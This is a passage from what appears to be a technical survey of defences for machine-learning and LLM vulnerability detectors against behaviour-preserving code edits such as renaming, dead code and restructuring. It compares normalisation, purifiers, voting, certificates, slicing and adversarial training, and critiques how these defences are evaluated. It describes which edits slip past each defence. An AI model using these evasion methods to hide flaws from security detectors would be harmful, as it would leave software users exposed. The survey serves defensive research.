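Since 2025 researchers have increasingly trained LLM detectors by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, receives a score for it and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. *VULPO* (2025) scores both the reasoning and the verdict in the analyses the model writes during training, so a correct verdict with a wrong explanation earns less than one with a correct account of how the flaw arises. It also scales the reward by the difficulty of the example. A second LLM, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, judges the analyses,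 so the training depends on the reliability of its judgments.

*VULPO* may improve robustness indirectly, because a model that has to explain the flaw benefits less from memorising names. It uses no edited copies and makes no assumption about an attacker, and its reward does not measure whether the model withstands renaming.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) makes the attacker part of the training again. It trains a population of attacking models and a population of detectors against each other, with checks that execute the code. The method has the same structure as adversarial training, but uses trained attackers instead of a search through a list of edits. As the detectors improve, the attackers have to find new attacks, so the examples do not become outdated as they do in the one-round shortcut. Using populations also guards against a common problem with a single pair, in which the detector learns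 to counter its opponent's latest attack but loses its defence against the previous one.

The detectors were Qwen models with 7 billion and 9 billion parameters, so the method can be used with open-weight LLMs. The smaller one scored 87.0% on the application it trained on and 64.8% on unseen applications, so much of what it learned was specific to one program. Although the training does not use a fixed catalogue of edits, it has a similar limit, because the detector trains only on the attacks that its opponents find. An attacker with a stronger model or a different starting point may find others.

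## Defences that change what the detector is given to read

Retraining requires access to the detector's weights and prepares the detector mainly for edits like those in its training set. A defender can instead process the code before it reaches the detector. Several of the methods below need only the detector's outputs, so they also work for an LLM behind an API.

### Normalisation

Normalisation rewrites every program into a standard form. A simple normaliser deletes comments, fixes the layout and numbers the variables in order of appearance. It turns the original `copy_items` function, with its overflowing multiplication, into this:

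```c
char *f0(const char *v0, unsigned int v1)
{
    unsigned int v2 = v1 * 16;
    char *v3 = malloc(v2);
    if (v3 == NULL)
        return NULL;
    for (unsigned int v4 = 0; v4 < v1; v4++)
        memcpy(v3 + v4 * 16, v0 + v4 * 16, 16);
    return v3;
}
```

The edited version becomes the same text plus the dead branch, `if (0) { v2 = 0; }`. The renamed variable and added comment no longer make a difference. The library functions `malloc` and `memcpy` keep their names, because those names determine what the code does.

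Write N for the normaliser, f for the detector and t for an edit. Suppose that N(t(x)) = N(x) for every program x and every edit t of some kind. The defended detector answers f(N(x)), so

```
f(N(t(x))) = f(N(x))
```

and no edit of that kind can change the answer. Nor can several in a row, since N(t₂(t₁(x))) = N(t₁(x)) = N(x). The argument assumes nothing about f, so it holds even against an attacker who knows every weight. Adversarial training can't promise this, because it only lowers the loss on the copies that its search happens to find.

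Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, proved a general version for models that identify the programmer who wrote a piece of code. They draw an arrow from one program to another wherever an edit on the attacker's list turns the first into the second. Programs connected by any chain of arrows form a group. If N maps every program in a group to the same member of that group, any classifier that reads N's output is robust to all the listed edits, in any number and order. Mapping every program to one text would also give robustness, but the classifier could then give only one answer, so N should merge no more programs than robustness requires.

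Merging can reduce accuracy, because a new edit on the list may join two groups whose most likely labels differ, and the classifier must then be wrong about one of them. This is a serious problem when the task is to recognise an author's style. The loss should be smaller in vulnerability detection, because edits that preserve the flaw only connect programs with the same true label. But a detector that can't fully determine what the code does may use names as evidence and lose accuracy without them.

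In the authorship experiments, the attacker searched for damaging sequences of edits, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops and swapping one printing function for another. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues report that accuracy under attack was over 45% higher with N than with adversarial training. Training with N took less than 12 hours instead of more than 20 days, because N processes each program once while adversarial training keeps searching for new edits.

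### Where the guarantee ends

Normalising code guarantees the same prediction only for edits that the normalisation undoes. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested four other edits: negating branch conditions, splitting compound conditions into separate branches, converting loops and reversing comparison operators. Standardising names and stripping comments undoes none of these, and most of the models lost performance to varying degrees.

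Even a normaliser that handles renaming perfectly can make a small edit of another kind look larger. If an attacker swaps two independent declarations, the numbering scheme swaps their numbers, and the change spreads to every later use of the two variables. An unused variable declared at the top of a function shifts all the numbers after it.

A normaliser cannot remove all dead code. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) notes that recognising unreachable code is undecidable in general. For example, a statement placed after a call to an arbitrary program runs only if that program finishes, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. A normaliser can still handle simple cases. If it dropped branches whose condition is the constant 0, as compilers do, the two versions of `copy_items` would become identical. But it has to keep any code it cannot prove dead, since deleting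 live code might delete the flaw. An attacker can therefore put dead code behind a condition that is always false but that the normaliser fails to prove false.

Sun and colleagues (2026) found that stripping comments and preprocessor directives stopped the attacks hidden there but not those that used renaming or dead branches.

Names and comments may also carry useful information. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* tests a defence that replaces every variable name with the same "unknown" marker, so renaming variables cannot affect the model. However, the marker also makes variables indistinguishable from one another. In `copy_items`, the detector could no longer tell whether `malloc` receives the product or the original count. Numbered names avoid this problem but still discard words such as `length` or `password`, which hint at what the code is meant to do.

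### Purification

A purifier changes only the parts of the code that look suspicious. An early one, also in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, represents each name as a vector and finds the variable whose name lies furthest from the average of the other names and constants in the function. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the purifier replaces that name with the "unknown" marker. This keeps most names but loses the guarantee, because an attacker can look for a misleading name that lies close to the others. The evaluation assumed that the attacker had no access to the purifier.

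*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model both to detect suspicious names and to replace them. Mu and colleagues ran four renaming attacks on three small code models and collected more than 50,000 edited programs that had fooled them. GPT-4 scored how natural the names looked from 1 to 5, giving most programs a 1 or a 2, and then rewrote the programs with more natural names. Mu and colleagues kept the rewrites that restored the attacked model's correct answer, about 46,000, and used the scores and rewrites to fine-tune a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. This model scores incoming code, treats a score of 2 or less as a sign of attack, and replaces the suspicious names.

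The purifier was trained on half of the rewrites and tested on the other half. Before any attack, the vulnerability detectors were about 99% accurate on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of test programs. The table gives the share of successful attacks after which each defence restored the right answer, first for the four attacks used to build the purifier and then for a fifth renaming attack that was not used to build it.

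| Detector | Adversarial fine-tuning, four attacks | Purifier, four attacks | Adversarial fine-tuning, new attack | Purifier, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 93.4% | 66.0% | 97.3% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 87.3% |

The purifier's advantage is clearest on the new attack, which suggests that unnatural names are a more general clue than the patterns a fine-tuned detector learns. But the new attack also works by renaming, so these results provide little evidence about attacks that use dead code or restructured loops.

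The test was also easier than real use. The attacks targeted the bare detectors, so no attacker had to find names that the purifier would classify as natural. Mu and colleagues had also already removed the programs that GPT-4 could not repair, so the test half probably contains few difficult cases. The figures come close to the restored share, but they don't count any correct predictions that the purifier makes wrong. At the threshold of 2, the purifier wrongly flagged 3.9% of clean vulnerability-detection programs, and at 3 it flagged 7.3%.

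A language model that rewrites a function may change more than the names, and might even repair the flaw. A correct verdict from the detector does not rule this out. Normalising the names in both versions is a quick check, because the two must then be identical if the model changed only names.

Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, had built a similar system, CodeDenoise, to correct ordinary mistakes. It works in three steps:

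1. It makes copies of the program with one randomly renamed variable each. If most copies get a different answer from the original, it treats the original answer as a likely mistake.
2. It ranks the names by attention and assumes that those with the most attention caused the mistake.
3. It hides the top-ranked name and asks a second model, fine-tuned on programs that the first one classified correctly, to fill the gap. It stops as soon as the answer changes. Otherwise it keeps the new name if this lowered the model's confidence, and moves on to the next name.

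Across 18 models, CodeDenoise corrected about 22% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 0.1% of the right ones wrong. It took about half a second per program. Tian and colleagues did not test it against attacks or on a vulnerability dataset. The task closest to vulnerability detection was predicting whether a programming-contest submission would fail, and how.

For a detector with only two answers, the third step searches for names that reverse the verdict, just as a renaming attack does. Only the first step limits the search to verdicts that are probably wrong. When Tian and colleagues removed the first step on the contest task, the system turned 13.3% of the right answers into wrong ones, up from 0.28%. An attacker whose edit fools the detector on most of the randomly renamed copies would get past the first step.

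### Flags from the model's internal activity

A defender can also look for signs of an attack in how the model processes the code, rather than in the names the code contains. In a master's thesis, *Natural Attack and Defense for Pre-trained Models of Code Analysis*, Huang (2024) recorded the function calls that the CodeBERT software makes while it reads a program, including their number, return values and running times. Huang then trained a neural network to tell from these records whether a renaming attack had altered the code. The network's accuracy depended on which of two features of the records it used, ranging from 62% to 72.2% for normal code, from 70% to 89.1% for malicious code and from 69.3% to 71.6% for a mixture.

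Even at the best of these figures, most flags would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 submitted programs are attacked and that flagging is correct for 89.1% of both the attacked and the untouched programs. It would catch 89 attacks but also flag 1,079 untouched programs, so about one flag in 13 would be correct. A flag also does not show whether the code is vulnerable, so someone still has to review it.

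### Voting over edited copies

A defender can also make several randomly edited copies of a function, run the detector on each and take the majority answer. Suppose the detector is right on 60% of all the copies it could receive of one function. With five independently drawn copies, the majority is right with probability

```
10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68
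```

Majority voting over altered copies of a function amplifies whatever tendency the detector already has on that function. With five copies and independent errors, a detector that is right on 60% of copies produces a correct majority 68% of the time, while one that is right on 40% does so 32% of the time. With 101 copies, these results become about 98% and 2%.

The 60% accuracy has to hold for each function. If a detector is right on every copy of 60 functions and wrong on every copy of 40 others, its average accuracy over all copies is also 60%, but voting changes none of its answers.

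Voting helps when small changes to the attacker's edit undo its effect. A search through thousands of names may end on one that fools the detector only in its exact spelling. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, built a defence called ENBECOME on this observation. It picks 90% of the names in a function at random and inserts, deletes or replaces characters in them, making the same change at every occurrence of a name. It does this 100 times and takes a majority vote of the detector's answers.

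On CodeBERT, the share of edited functions that the model got wrong fell from 42.4% to 9.7%, averaged over two renaming attacks and one that changes the code's structure. Two defences that retrain the model lowered it only to 21.8% and 27.3%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9% to 62.2%, though the abstract describes a drop. Using 100 copies took 0.72 seconds per function, compared with 0.01 to 0.015 seconds for the retrained models, and using 1,000 copies brought no further gain.

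Han and colleagues also tested two larger code models. The error rate under attack fell from 86.5% to 30.0% for StarCoder and from 68.7% to 28.7% for CodeLlama. But these models were only 50% and 48% accurate on clean code, which is about chance if the two labels are equally common, so the results give little evidence of how well voting would protect a competent LLM detector. An attacker can also search for names that keep working after small changes. Sun and colleagues found that a five-copy vote helped only slightly against names optimised on the detector itself.

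### From votes to a certificate

A large majority can also prove that small edits cannot change the outcome. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the theorem for continuous inputs such as images. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies. If the leading answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change to the image smaller than

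```
R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))
```

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. R is the straight-line distance between two images, taken as lists of pixel values.

Code has no such distance, so Han and colleagues count changed names. Their proof imagines that each copy keeps k of a function's h names, chosen at random, and hides the rest. Suppose the attacker has changed r names. If a copy keeps none of them, the original and the attacked function look the same in that copy and the detector must give the same answer. Only copies that keep at least one changed name can differ, and their share is

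```
β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The attack can therefore lower the share of votes for an answer by at most β. If that share exceeds 0.5 by more than β, the majority stands.

Suppose a function has seven names and each copy keeps one of them. Then β is 1/7 if one name is changed and 2/7 if two are. If 75% of all copies vote "vulnerable", changing one name leaves at least 61%, which is still a majority, so the verdict cannot change. Changing two names could leave as little as 46%, so the verdict could change.

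The published theorem uses a smaller bound, β multiplied by the highest plausible vote share. If that share is 85%, the loss from two changed names shrinks from 0.29 to 0.24, which leaves 51%, enough to certify the verdict. But the multiplication assumes that whether the detector is right on a copy does not depend on which names the copy keeps. This assumption is doubtful under a renaming attack, because the attacker picks the names that most affect the detector's output.

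The proof also assumes that names are hidden completely, while ENBECOME only changes some of their characters. A slightly misspelt original name and a slightly misspelt replacement still differ, so the copies do not become identical as the proof requires. Han and colleagues report that, on average, the certificate covers changes to 1.63 of the 6.55 names in a function, but it does not strictly apply to the copies that the detector reads.

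A defender could close both gaps by actually hiding the names and using β alone. The certificate would then be sound, although the detector would have to read code with most of its names missing. But a certificate for one or two names offers little protection against attackers who can rename every variable in the code they submit, whereas normalisation covers that case completely.

### Slices chosen by program analysis

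A slice is the part of a program that can affect a chosen point in it. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) gives its detector slices instead of whole functions, so much of the code an attacker might alter never reaches the detector. The system first converts the program into a code property graph, which combines the program's syntax, the order in which statements can run and the dependencies between them. One fine-tuned LLM with 32 billion parameters writes a query that looks for suspicious paths, for example from a length read from the network to a function that copies that many bytes. A program-analysis tool runs the query, finds the variables along the path and adds all code that influences them. A second fine-tuned LLM then labels the resulting slice vulnerable or safe.

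Slicing removed between 68% and 91% of the code, depending on the dataset, and cut one 85-line network driver function to 18 lines. It also removes comments and any inserted code that has no connection to the path. But the dead branch in the edited `copy_items` would probably survive, because it assigns to `n`, which determines how much memory `malloc` reserves. A slicer that does not evaluate the condition `if (0)` has to keep that assignment.

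Lekssays and colleagues tested the classifier under four kinds of edit. Removing comments made no difference, since slices contain none. The other results, as F1 scores, were:

| Dataset | Clean | Parameters renamed | Dead code inserted | Body moved to a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI (programs written by LLMs) | 80.8% | 80.8% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| PrimeVul | 62.1% | 64.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
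| SVEN (real security fixes) | 70.5% | 61.4% | 62.8% | 70.0% |

The classifier was stable on FormAI, one of the two datasets it had trained on, but not on the others. On SVEN, which it had not seen in training, renaming the parameters reduced recall from 95% to 70%. The PrimeVul test had only 40 vulnerable functions, so the drop after dead-code insertion amounts to about five missed flaws.

Lekssays and colleagues edited the finished slices, not the original source code, so the table covers only the second half of the system. The first half is also a language model, which reads raw code and writes the queries, and it never saw an edited program. A poor query can keep the flaw out of the slice. Among 25 wrong verdicts that security experts examined, 40% of the queries had looked for a different type of flaw and 32% had missed necessary context.

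### Confirming a flaw by triggering it

The most direct evidence of a flaw is an input that triggers it. The 2026 agents that Zhu and colleagues tested had to produce such an input. Each agent read the code, suggested an input and ran the program on it, and a finding counted only if the flaw appeared.

Behaviour-preserving edits cannot affect this check. The same oversized `count` triggers the flaw in both versions of `copy_items`, whatever the variables are called. *Capture the Flags* (2026) relies on the same fact to test agents on hacking exercises. Its software generates variants of an exercise by inserting loops, conditionals, functions and comments that don't change the program's behaviour, so a strategy that works on the original works on every variant.

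Running the program therefore removes false alarms, including any that an edit has caused. The hypothetical detector from the first section flags 70 of 100 vulnerable functions and 90 of 900 safe ones, so 44% of its alarms are correct. If an agent triggers 50 of the 70 real flaws and none in the safe functions, every remaining alarm is correct, but recall falls from 70% to 50% because the agent fails to trigger the other 20 flaws. Some flaws also leave no obvious sign when triggered, such as a missing permission check that lets the program run normally for the wrong user.

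The check cannot recover a flaw that nobody tries to trigger, so if edits reduce the detector's findings from 70 to 35, the agent can confirm at most 35. The agent must also read the code correctly to find the right input, and edits can cause it to misread. This is why the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested succeeded less often on restructured code, although the flaws remained. Lekssays and colleagues describe the same trade-off for methods that run the program, which they say are more precise than reading the code but have difficulty covering all the paths through it.

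Confirmation can still help recover missed flaws indirectly. Since the agent discards false alarms, the defender can lower the score at which the detector flags a function and send more functions for testing. Some vulnerable functions that an edit had pushed just below the old threshold would then be tested. Each extra function the agent investigates adds computing time.

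## Tests against the authors' own attack, and why they are the usual test

Whether a defence looks successful depends on the attack in the test, and researchers usually choose the attack that supplied the defence's training examples. *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (2021) describes the design for models that turn code into vectors. The researchers apply an edit generator to the test programs to see how far the ordinary model falls, then apply a generator to the training programs and retrain the model on the originals and the edited copies together. For a vulnerability detector, the full procedure has four steps:

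1. Train the detector on clean code and record which test functions it gets right.
2. Edit those functions until the detector changes its answers, and record the attack success rate.
3. Run the same attack on training functions, add the edited copies with their labels unchanged, and retrain.
4. Test the retrained detector on edited test functions and report the improvement.

Papers differ most in step 4. The version that needs the least computation reuses the edited functions from the first attack, although those edits were selected to fool the old detector. A stricter version searches again for edits that fool the retrained detector, but usually uses the same kinds of edit.

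### Results on vulnerability detection

Jung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvCodeGen*, test their defence against their own attack, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrites vulnerable functions by 19 rules, such as renaming variables, converting loops and nesting conditions more deeply. On BigVul, the attack hid 68% to 72% of the flaws from CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. For each detector, the researchers collected about 430 rewrites that had fooled it. They fine-tuned the detector on the original data plus nine tenths of these rewrites and kept the last tenth for testing.

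CodeBERT's accuracy on the edited code rose from 37.2% to 97.7%, CodeT5's from 30.2% to 81.4% and UniXcoder's from 34.1% to 86.4%. If the undefended detectors had found all these flaws in the clean code, as a successful attack implies, these gains recovered 96%, 73% and 79% of the accuracy lost to the attack.

These figures come from very few functions. A tenth of 430 is 43, and CodeT5's 81.4% matches 35 out of 43. With so small a sample, its true rate could be anywhere between about 67% and 90%. CodeBERT's first score corresponds to 16 out of 43 and its second to 43 out of 44, which suggests the two test sets differed slightly.

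The undefended detectors' starting scores of 30% to 37% are also odd. A rewrite that has fooled a detector should fool it again, so these detectors should score 0% on a set of successful attacks. Their scores are close to the 28% to 32% they would get on all attacked functions, including those where the attack failed. The test set may therefore have included failed attacks, although the description mentions only successful ones.

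Wang and colleagues gave MARVEL, the defence that adds noise to the embeddings of names, a harder test by running three published attacks afresh on the hardened models. Two rename variables, and one combines renaming with restructuring. MARVEL's training used none of these attacks, though its noise is meant to imitate renaming. Over 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the average attack success rate fell from 59.4% to 31.0%.

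Only nine of those combinations concern vulnerability detection. Their average fell from 81.1% to 64.8%, much less than the fall from 54.0% to 22.5% on the other tasks. Most of the drop in the headline average therefore comes from tasks such as identifying a program's author or the problem it solves.

CodeBERT classifies 64.4% of clean Devign functions correctly. One renaming attack reverses 58.7% of those correct answers, which leaves it right on about 26.6% of functions. With MARVEL, clean accuracy is 63.2% and the attack success rate is 30.0%, which leaves 44.2%. MARVEL therefore restores an estimated (44.2 − 26.6) ÷ (64.4 − 26.6), or about 47%, of the accuracy lost to the attack.

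That is the best of the nine results. Against the other renaming attack, the same detector recovered only 1% of its loss. The average over all nine is about 21%. These are estimates, because Wang and colleagues attacked only functions with at least one local variable. They also counted a change of answer in either direction as a success, whereas attack success rates elsewhere usually cover only missed vulnerabilities.

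Two other defences have no attack test. Chen and colleagues conclude that one of them, EDAT, makes models more resilient to obfuscated code, but their experiments use only clean BigVul functions and so don't measure robustness. On these functions, EDAT raised F1 for predicting the type of flaw from 59.7% to 72.8% with CodeBERT, from 62.6% to 73.9% with GraphCodeBERT and from 64.3% (62.5% in the paper's introduction) to 74.8% with CodeT5.

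Cao and colleagues likewise tested Coca's three detectors on clean functions, drawn from five merged datasets. F1 rose from 32.0% to 35.9% for Devign, from 34.6% to 38.1% for the graph network ReVeal, and from 27.2% to 32.3% for DeepWuKong, another graph network. The closest they came to testing robustness was a test of tools that explain a detector's verdicts. With the hardened ReVeal, the best earlier tool picked out statements that overlapped 36.3% with those marked as relevant to the flaw, up from 28.9%. This fits their aim of better explanations, but such tools work by removing statements, which changes what a program does, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to behaviour-preserving edits.

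Some attack papers recommend retraining without testing it. Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga (2025), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, edited 42 vulnerable Python samples by renaming variables, splitting text strings and adding statements that do nothing. They report that one detector's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 59.5% and another's from 98.8% to 40.4%. They suggest adversarial training as a defence but did not retrain either detector.

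The reported falls also come from comparing two kinds of test set. The first accuracy in each pair was measured on both safe and vulnerable code, while all 42 edited samples were vulnerable, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. The detectors' original recall was 80.8% and 91.3%, which makes the falls about 21 and 51 points instead of 38 and 58. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers picked the 42 samples for their obvious signs of the flaw and give no score for those samples before editing.

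### Results on other code tasks

The strongest results for adversarial training come from tasks other than vulnerability detection. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their retrained method-naming models by rerunning the gradient-guided search they had used in training, with the same eight kinds of edit.

Seq2seq reads a program as a sequence of tokens. Averaged over four datasets, its F1 was 33.3% on clean code and 19.7% under attack. Adversarial training raised the attacked score to 33.5%, which restored 101% of the lost F1. The share can exceed 100% because training on edited programs also raised the clean score, by 7.3 points on one Python dataset. Code2seq reads paths through the program's syntax tree. Its attacked score rose only from 22.2% to 28.1%, against a clean score of 39.4%, which restored 34% of the lost F1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that one edit can alter many of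 the paths code2seq reads, which would make it harder to protect.

Training on single edits also helped against a random sample of sequences that combined five edits of the same kinds. On one Java dataset, these sequences cut the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3% to 9.8%, and the retrained model's from 37.8% to 29.7%. Retraining therefore restored 88% of the score the ordinary model had lost.

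*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) presents CARROT, a framework that uses one attack to find a model's weaknesses, measure its robustness and supply examples for retraining. The attack renames variables and inserts statements that have no effect. The researchers attacked models for three tasks: deciding which problem a program solves, whether two programs do the same thing, and whether a contest submission will fail. They retrained models for only the first two, so there is no defence result for the third, which is the closest to vulnerability detection.

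Retraining multiplied the robustness score by 5.3 on average. The largest gain was for a recurrent network that classifies programs by the problem they solve. Its score rose nearly fourteenfold, from 1.4% to 19.4%. The ratio is large mainly because the starting score was close to zero. If the score is read as accuracy under the worst attack, the attack cut the network's clean accuracy of 95.6% by 94.2 points, and retraining restored 18 of them, or 19%.

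### The results side by side

The table separates work on vulnerability detection from work on other tasks. A dash means that the researchers did not attack the defended model.

| Work and task | Edits in training | Edits in testing | Was the test attack new? | Score before → after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability detection** | | | | |
| Jung and colleagues | 19 kinds, written by a language model | The same 19 kinds | No, apparently held-out examples from the same attack | Accuracy on edited code: CodeBERT 37.2% → 97.7%, CodeT5 30.2% → 81.4%, UniXcoder 34.1% → 86.4% |
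| Wang and colleagues | Noise on the embeddings of names | Renaming, and renaming with restructuring | Yes, published attacks run on the hardened models | Attack success rate: 81.1% → 64.8% |
| Chen and colleagues (type of flaw) | Noise on the embeddings of names | None | – | Clean F1: 59.7% → 72.8%, 62.6% → 73.9%, 64.3% → 74.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Six kinds, chosen at random | None | – | Clean F1: 32.0% → 35.9%, 34.6% → 38.1%, 27.2% → 32.3% |
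| **Other code tasks** | | | | |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues (method names) | Eight kinds, one at a time | The same eight kinds | Search rerun, kinds unchanged | F1 under attack: seq2seq 19.7% → 33.5%, code2seq 22.2% → 28.1% |
| *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (program classification) | Renaming and inserted statements | The same two kinds | Search rerun, kinds unchanged | Worst-case score of a recurrent network: 1.4% → 19.4% |
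| Wang and colleagues (three other tasks, four datasets) | Noise on the embeddings of names | Renaming, and renaming with restructuring | Yes, published attacks run on the hardened models | Attack success rate: 54.0% → 22.5% |

Only the first two rows show what happens when someone attacks a hardened vulnerability detector. In those rows, the restored share is 73% to 96% when the test examples came from the attack used in training, and about 21% when the attacks came from elsewhere and were run afresh. The difference can't be attributed to the test alone, because the defences, datasets and ways of counting also differ.

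All the retrained models are small and old by 2026 standards. Jung and colleagues also attacked StarCoder2, which has 3 billion parameters, and hid 81.5% of the BigVul flaws from it, more than from any other detector. But they retrained only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### What a good score shows

A good score in a same-attack test shows that the model can learn to cope with the attack's edits. Retraining doesn't always achieve this, even on familiar edits. In experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, plain data augmentation left code2seq's average score under attack unchanged at about 22%, although the attack used the same kinds of edit. Only the methods that picked the worst kind of edit for each program helped.

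A model's score against the attack used in its training doesn't show how well it handles other edits. In the CARROT experiments, the researchers retrained one network on programs with renamed identifiers, which made it more robust to renaming. When they then attacked it by inserting statements, it reached only 87% of the score it had before retraining.

Such a test also doesn't show what the model has learned about the edits. Jung and colleagues' attack uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite only vulnerable functions, so every rewrite in the training data and the test was labelled "vulnerable". A detector could do well by learning to recognise GPT-4o-mini's way of rewriting code and answering "vulnerable" whenever it appears.

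Another experiment by Jung and colleagues suggests that this shortcut was available. They trained a separate CodeBERT classifier to tell clean code from rewritten code, and it was right 82% to 84% of the time. A detector that relied on the shortcut would have raised false alarms on safe functions rewritten in the same way, but the retraining test contained none. They state that performance on clean code did not suffer, but a detector that used the shortcut would pass that check too, because clean code lacks the rewriter's style.

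A defence can also do well in its first tests and then fail when other researchers attack it. Wang and colleagues compared their own method, MARVEL, with SPACE, an earlier method that also trains on shifted embeddings and that they say had proved effective. On vulnerability detection, the three attacks succeeded 83.0% of the time against models hardened with SPACE and 81.1% of the time against undefended ones. Wang and colleagues had less reason to make SPACE perform as well as it could, but a generally robust model should still resist attacks better than an undefended one.

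### Why the design is the norm

One reason is that the paper is often about the attack. Jung and colleagues present retraining as a way to assess their attack's "robustness against countermeasures", so they are testing the attack. Only one of their eight tables covers defences. The others cover the rewriting rules, the detectors' clean scores, the attack's success and the validity of the rewrites. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) is also about attacks and mentions retraining as a potential remedy. Farasat and colleagues only suggest it.

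These papers document what the researchers set out to measure. A plausible inference is that the researchers have little incentive to test the retrained detector against a second attack. A large gain after retraining makes the first attack's examples look useful, and a second attack that broke the retrained detector would add work without strengthening the paper's main claim.

Checking edits is also slow. Experts spent 105 hours on 200 edited programs for Li, Tang and colleagues, or just over half an hour per program. At that rate, checking the 430 or so rewrites that Jung and colleagues collected for one detector would take about 225 hours. Checking one attack on Devign's standard test set of 2,732 functions would take about 1,430 hours, or 36 working weeks for one expert.

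Automatic checks take less work but are weaker. BigVul and Devign have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues tried their rules on 160 short C++ exercises that have them. All 160 still passed after one rewrite, but only 149 passed after four, the number used in the main attack. They report an average pass rate of 91.9% over the four stages, but their counts average 93.9%. For the vulnerable functions, they checked only whether a parser accepted the code.

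One of their rules, which turns an `if` statement into a `switch`, can change a program's behaviour in a way that a parser doesn't catch. In their illustration, the first branch of the `switch` runs only when the condition equals 1, whereas in C `if (count)` runs its first branch for any value other than 0. The two versions agree for a condition such as `count > 0`, which always yields 0 or 1, but they differ for `if (count)` when `count` is 2. If this change removed the flaw, retraining would teach the detector that a repaired function is vulnerable.

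Researchers who have built and checked one generator can use it for both training and testing without further work, while each additional kind of edit needs its own checks. This extra work is documented, but its influence on the choice of test is an inference.

The field also lacks a common set of attacks with agreed settings. Published attacks exist, and both Wang and colleagues and Jung and colleagues ran two of the same ones on the same three models, fine-tuned on Devign. The clean accuracies in the two studies are within 6 points of each other. The attack success rates are far apart:

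| Detector | Renaming attack, Wang and colleagues | Renaming attack, Jung and colleagues | Mixed attack, Wang and colleagues | Mixed attack, Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 58.7% | 22.2% | 97.8% | 29.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 80.6% | 40.0% | 98.5% | 19.1% |
| UniXcoder | 63.8% | 14.4% | 91.9% | 16.7% |

Several differences in method could explain the gap. Jung and colleagues counted only vulnerable functions that the detector switched to labelling safe, while Wang and colleagues counted changes in both directions. Jung and colleagues also limited each attack to 40 rounds with up to five candidates per token, and removed test functions that closely resembled others. MARVEL reduced the renaming attack's success against CodeBERT from 58.7% to 30.0%, a large improvement, but 30.0% would look like a setback next to 22.2%. A defence's score therefore means little without an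 undefended score from the same study.

Clean scores vary just as much between studies. UniXcoder's F1 on BigVul was 0.38 in Rahman and colleagues' study, about 0.85 in Wu and colleagues' and 0.94 in Jung and colleagues'. The studies have so little in common that researchers can't use another group's results as a baseline and have to rerun its attacks. This pushes them towards using their own attack, though that is again an inference. Wang and colleagues do document the outcome. They criticise earlier work on defences that change the model itself for reporting results against only one or a few types of attack, which leaves the defences' value against other types uncertain.

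Surveys can make narrow results look general. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models*, list eight adversarial training methods and the attacks each can resist. For a method that retrains on renamed programs, the attack listed is renaming, the same edit used in training. The entry for a method that matches CARROT includes defect detection among its tasks, although the CARROT researchers retrained no model for that task. A method that matches SPACE is listed as resisting natural-looking attacks on tasks that include defect detection. But in Wang and colleagues' test, the renaming attack designed to look natural succeeded against SPACE about as often as against undefended vulnerability detectors.

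Pan and colleagues credit adversarial training with adapting to many forms of attack, but also list limited adaptation to new attacks among its weaknesses. The same-attack results support the first claim only for attacks that the training covered.

Researchers have a reasonable case for this design, because a defence has to start from some known attack. The worst-case objective of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for example, is undefined until someone lists the permitted edits. Resisting those particular edits is also useful when the defender knows that attackers use them. The CARROT researchers recommend training on diverse kinds of edit, and they built their framework so that others can add new ones.

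The same-attack test is also a sensible first check, since a defence that fails against the edits it was trained on needs no further testing. Even defences that don't target a named attack are designed around assumptions about what an attacker will change. MARVEL adds noise only to names, and on vulnerability detection its estimated restored share averaged 39% against one renaming attack, 13% against the other, and 11% against the attack that also restructures code.

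## Tests on kinds of edit left out of training

An attacker can use any edit that preserves a program's behaviour, including kinds the defender never considered. A useful test of a defence therefore includes kinds of edit left out of training. Before 2023, most such tests used edits closely related to the training edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for example, trained models on renamings chosen by gradient search and tested them on random renamings. The defended models improved, but both edits change names, so the test doesn't show whether training on one kind of edit protects against another.

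### One edit in training, another in the test

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, designed a procedure that answers this question for any detector and any list of edits:

1. Train the detector on clean code and score it on clean test code.
2. Apply one edit to every test function and score the same detector again.
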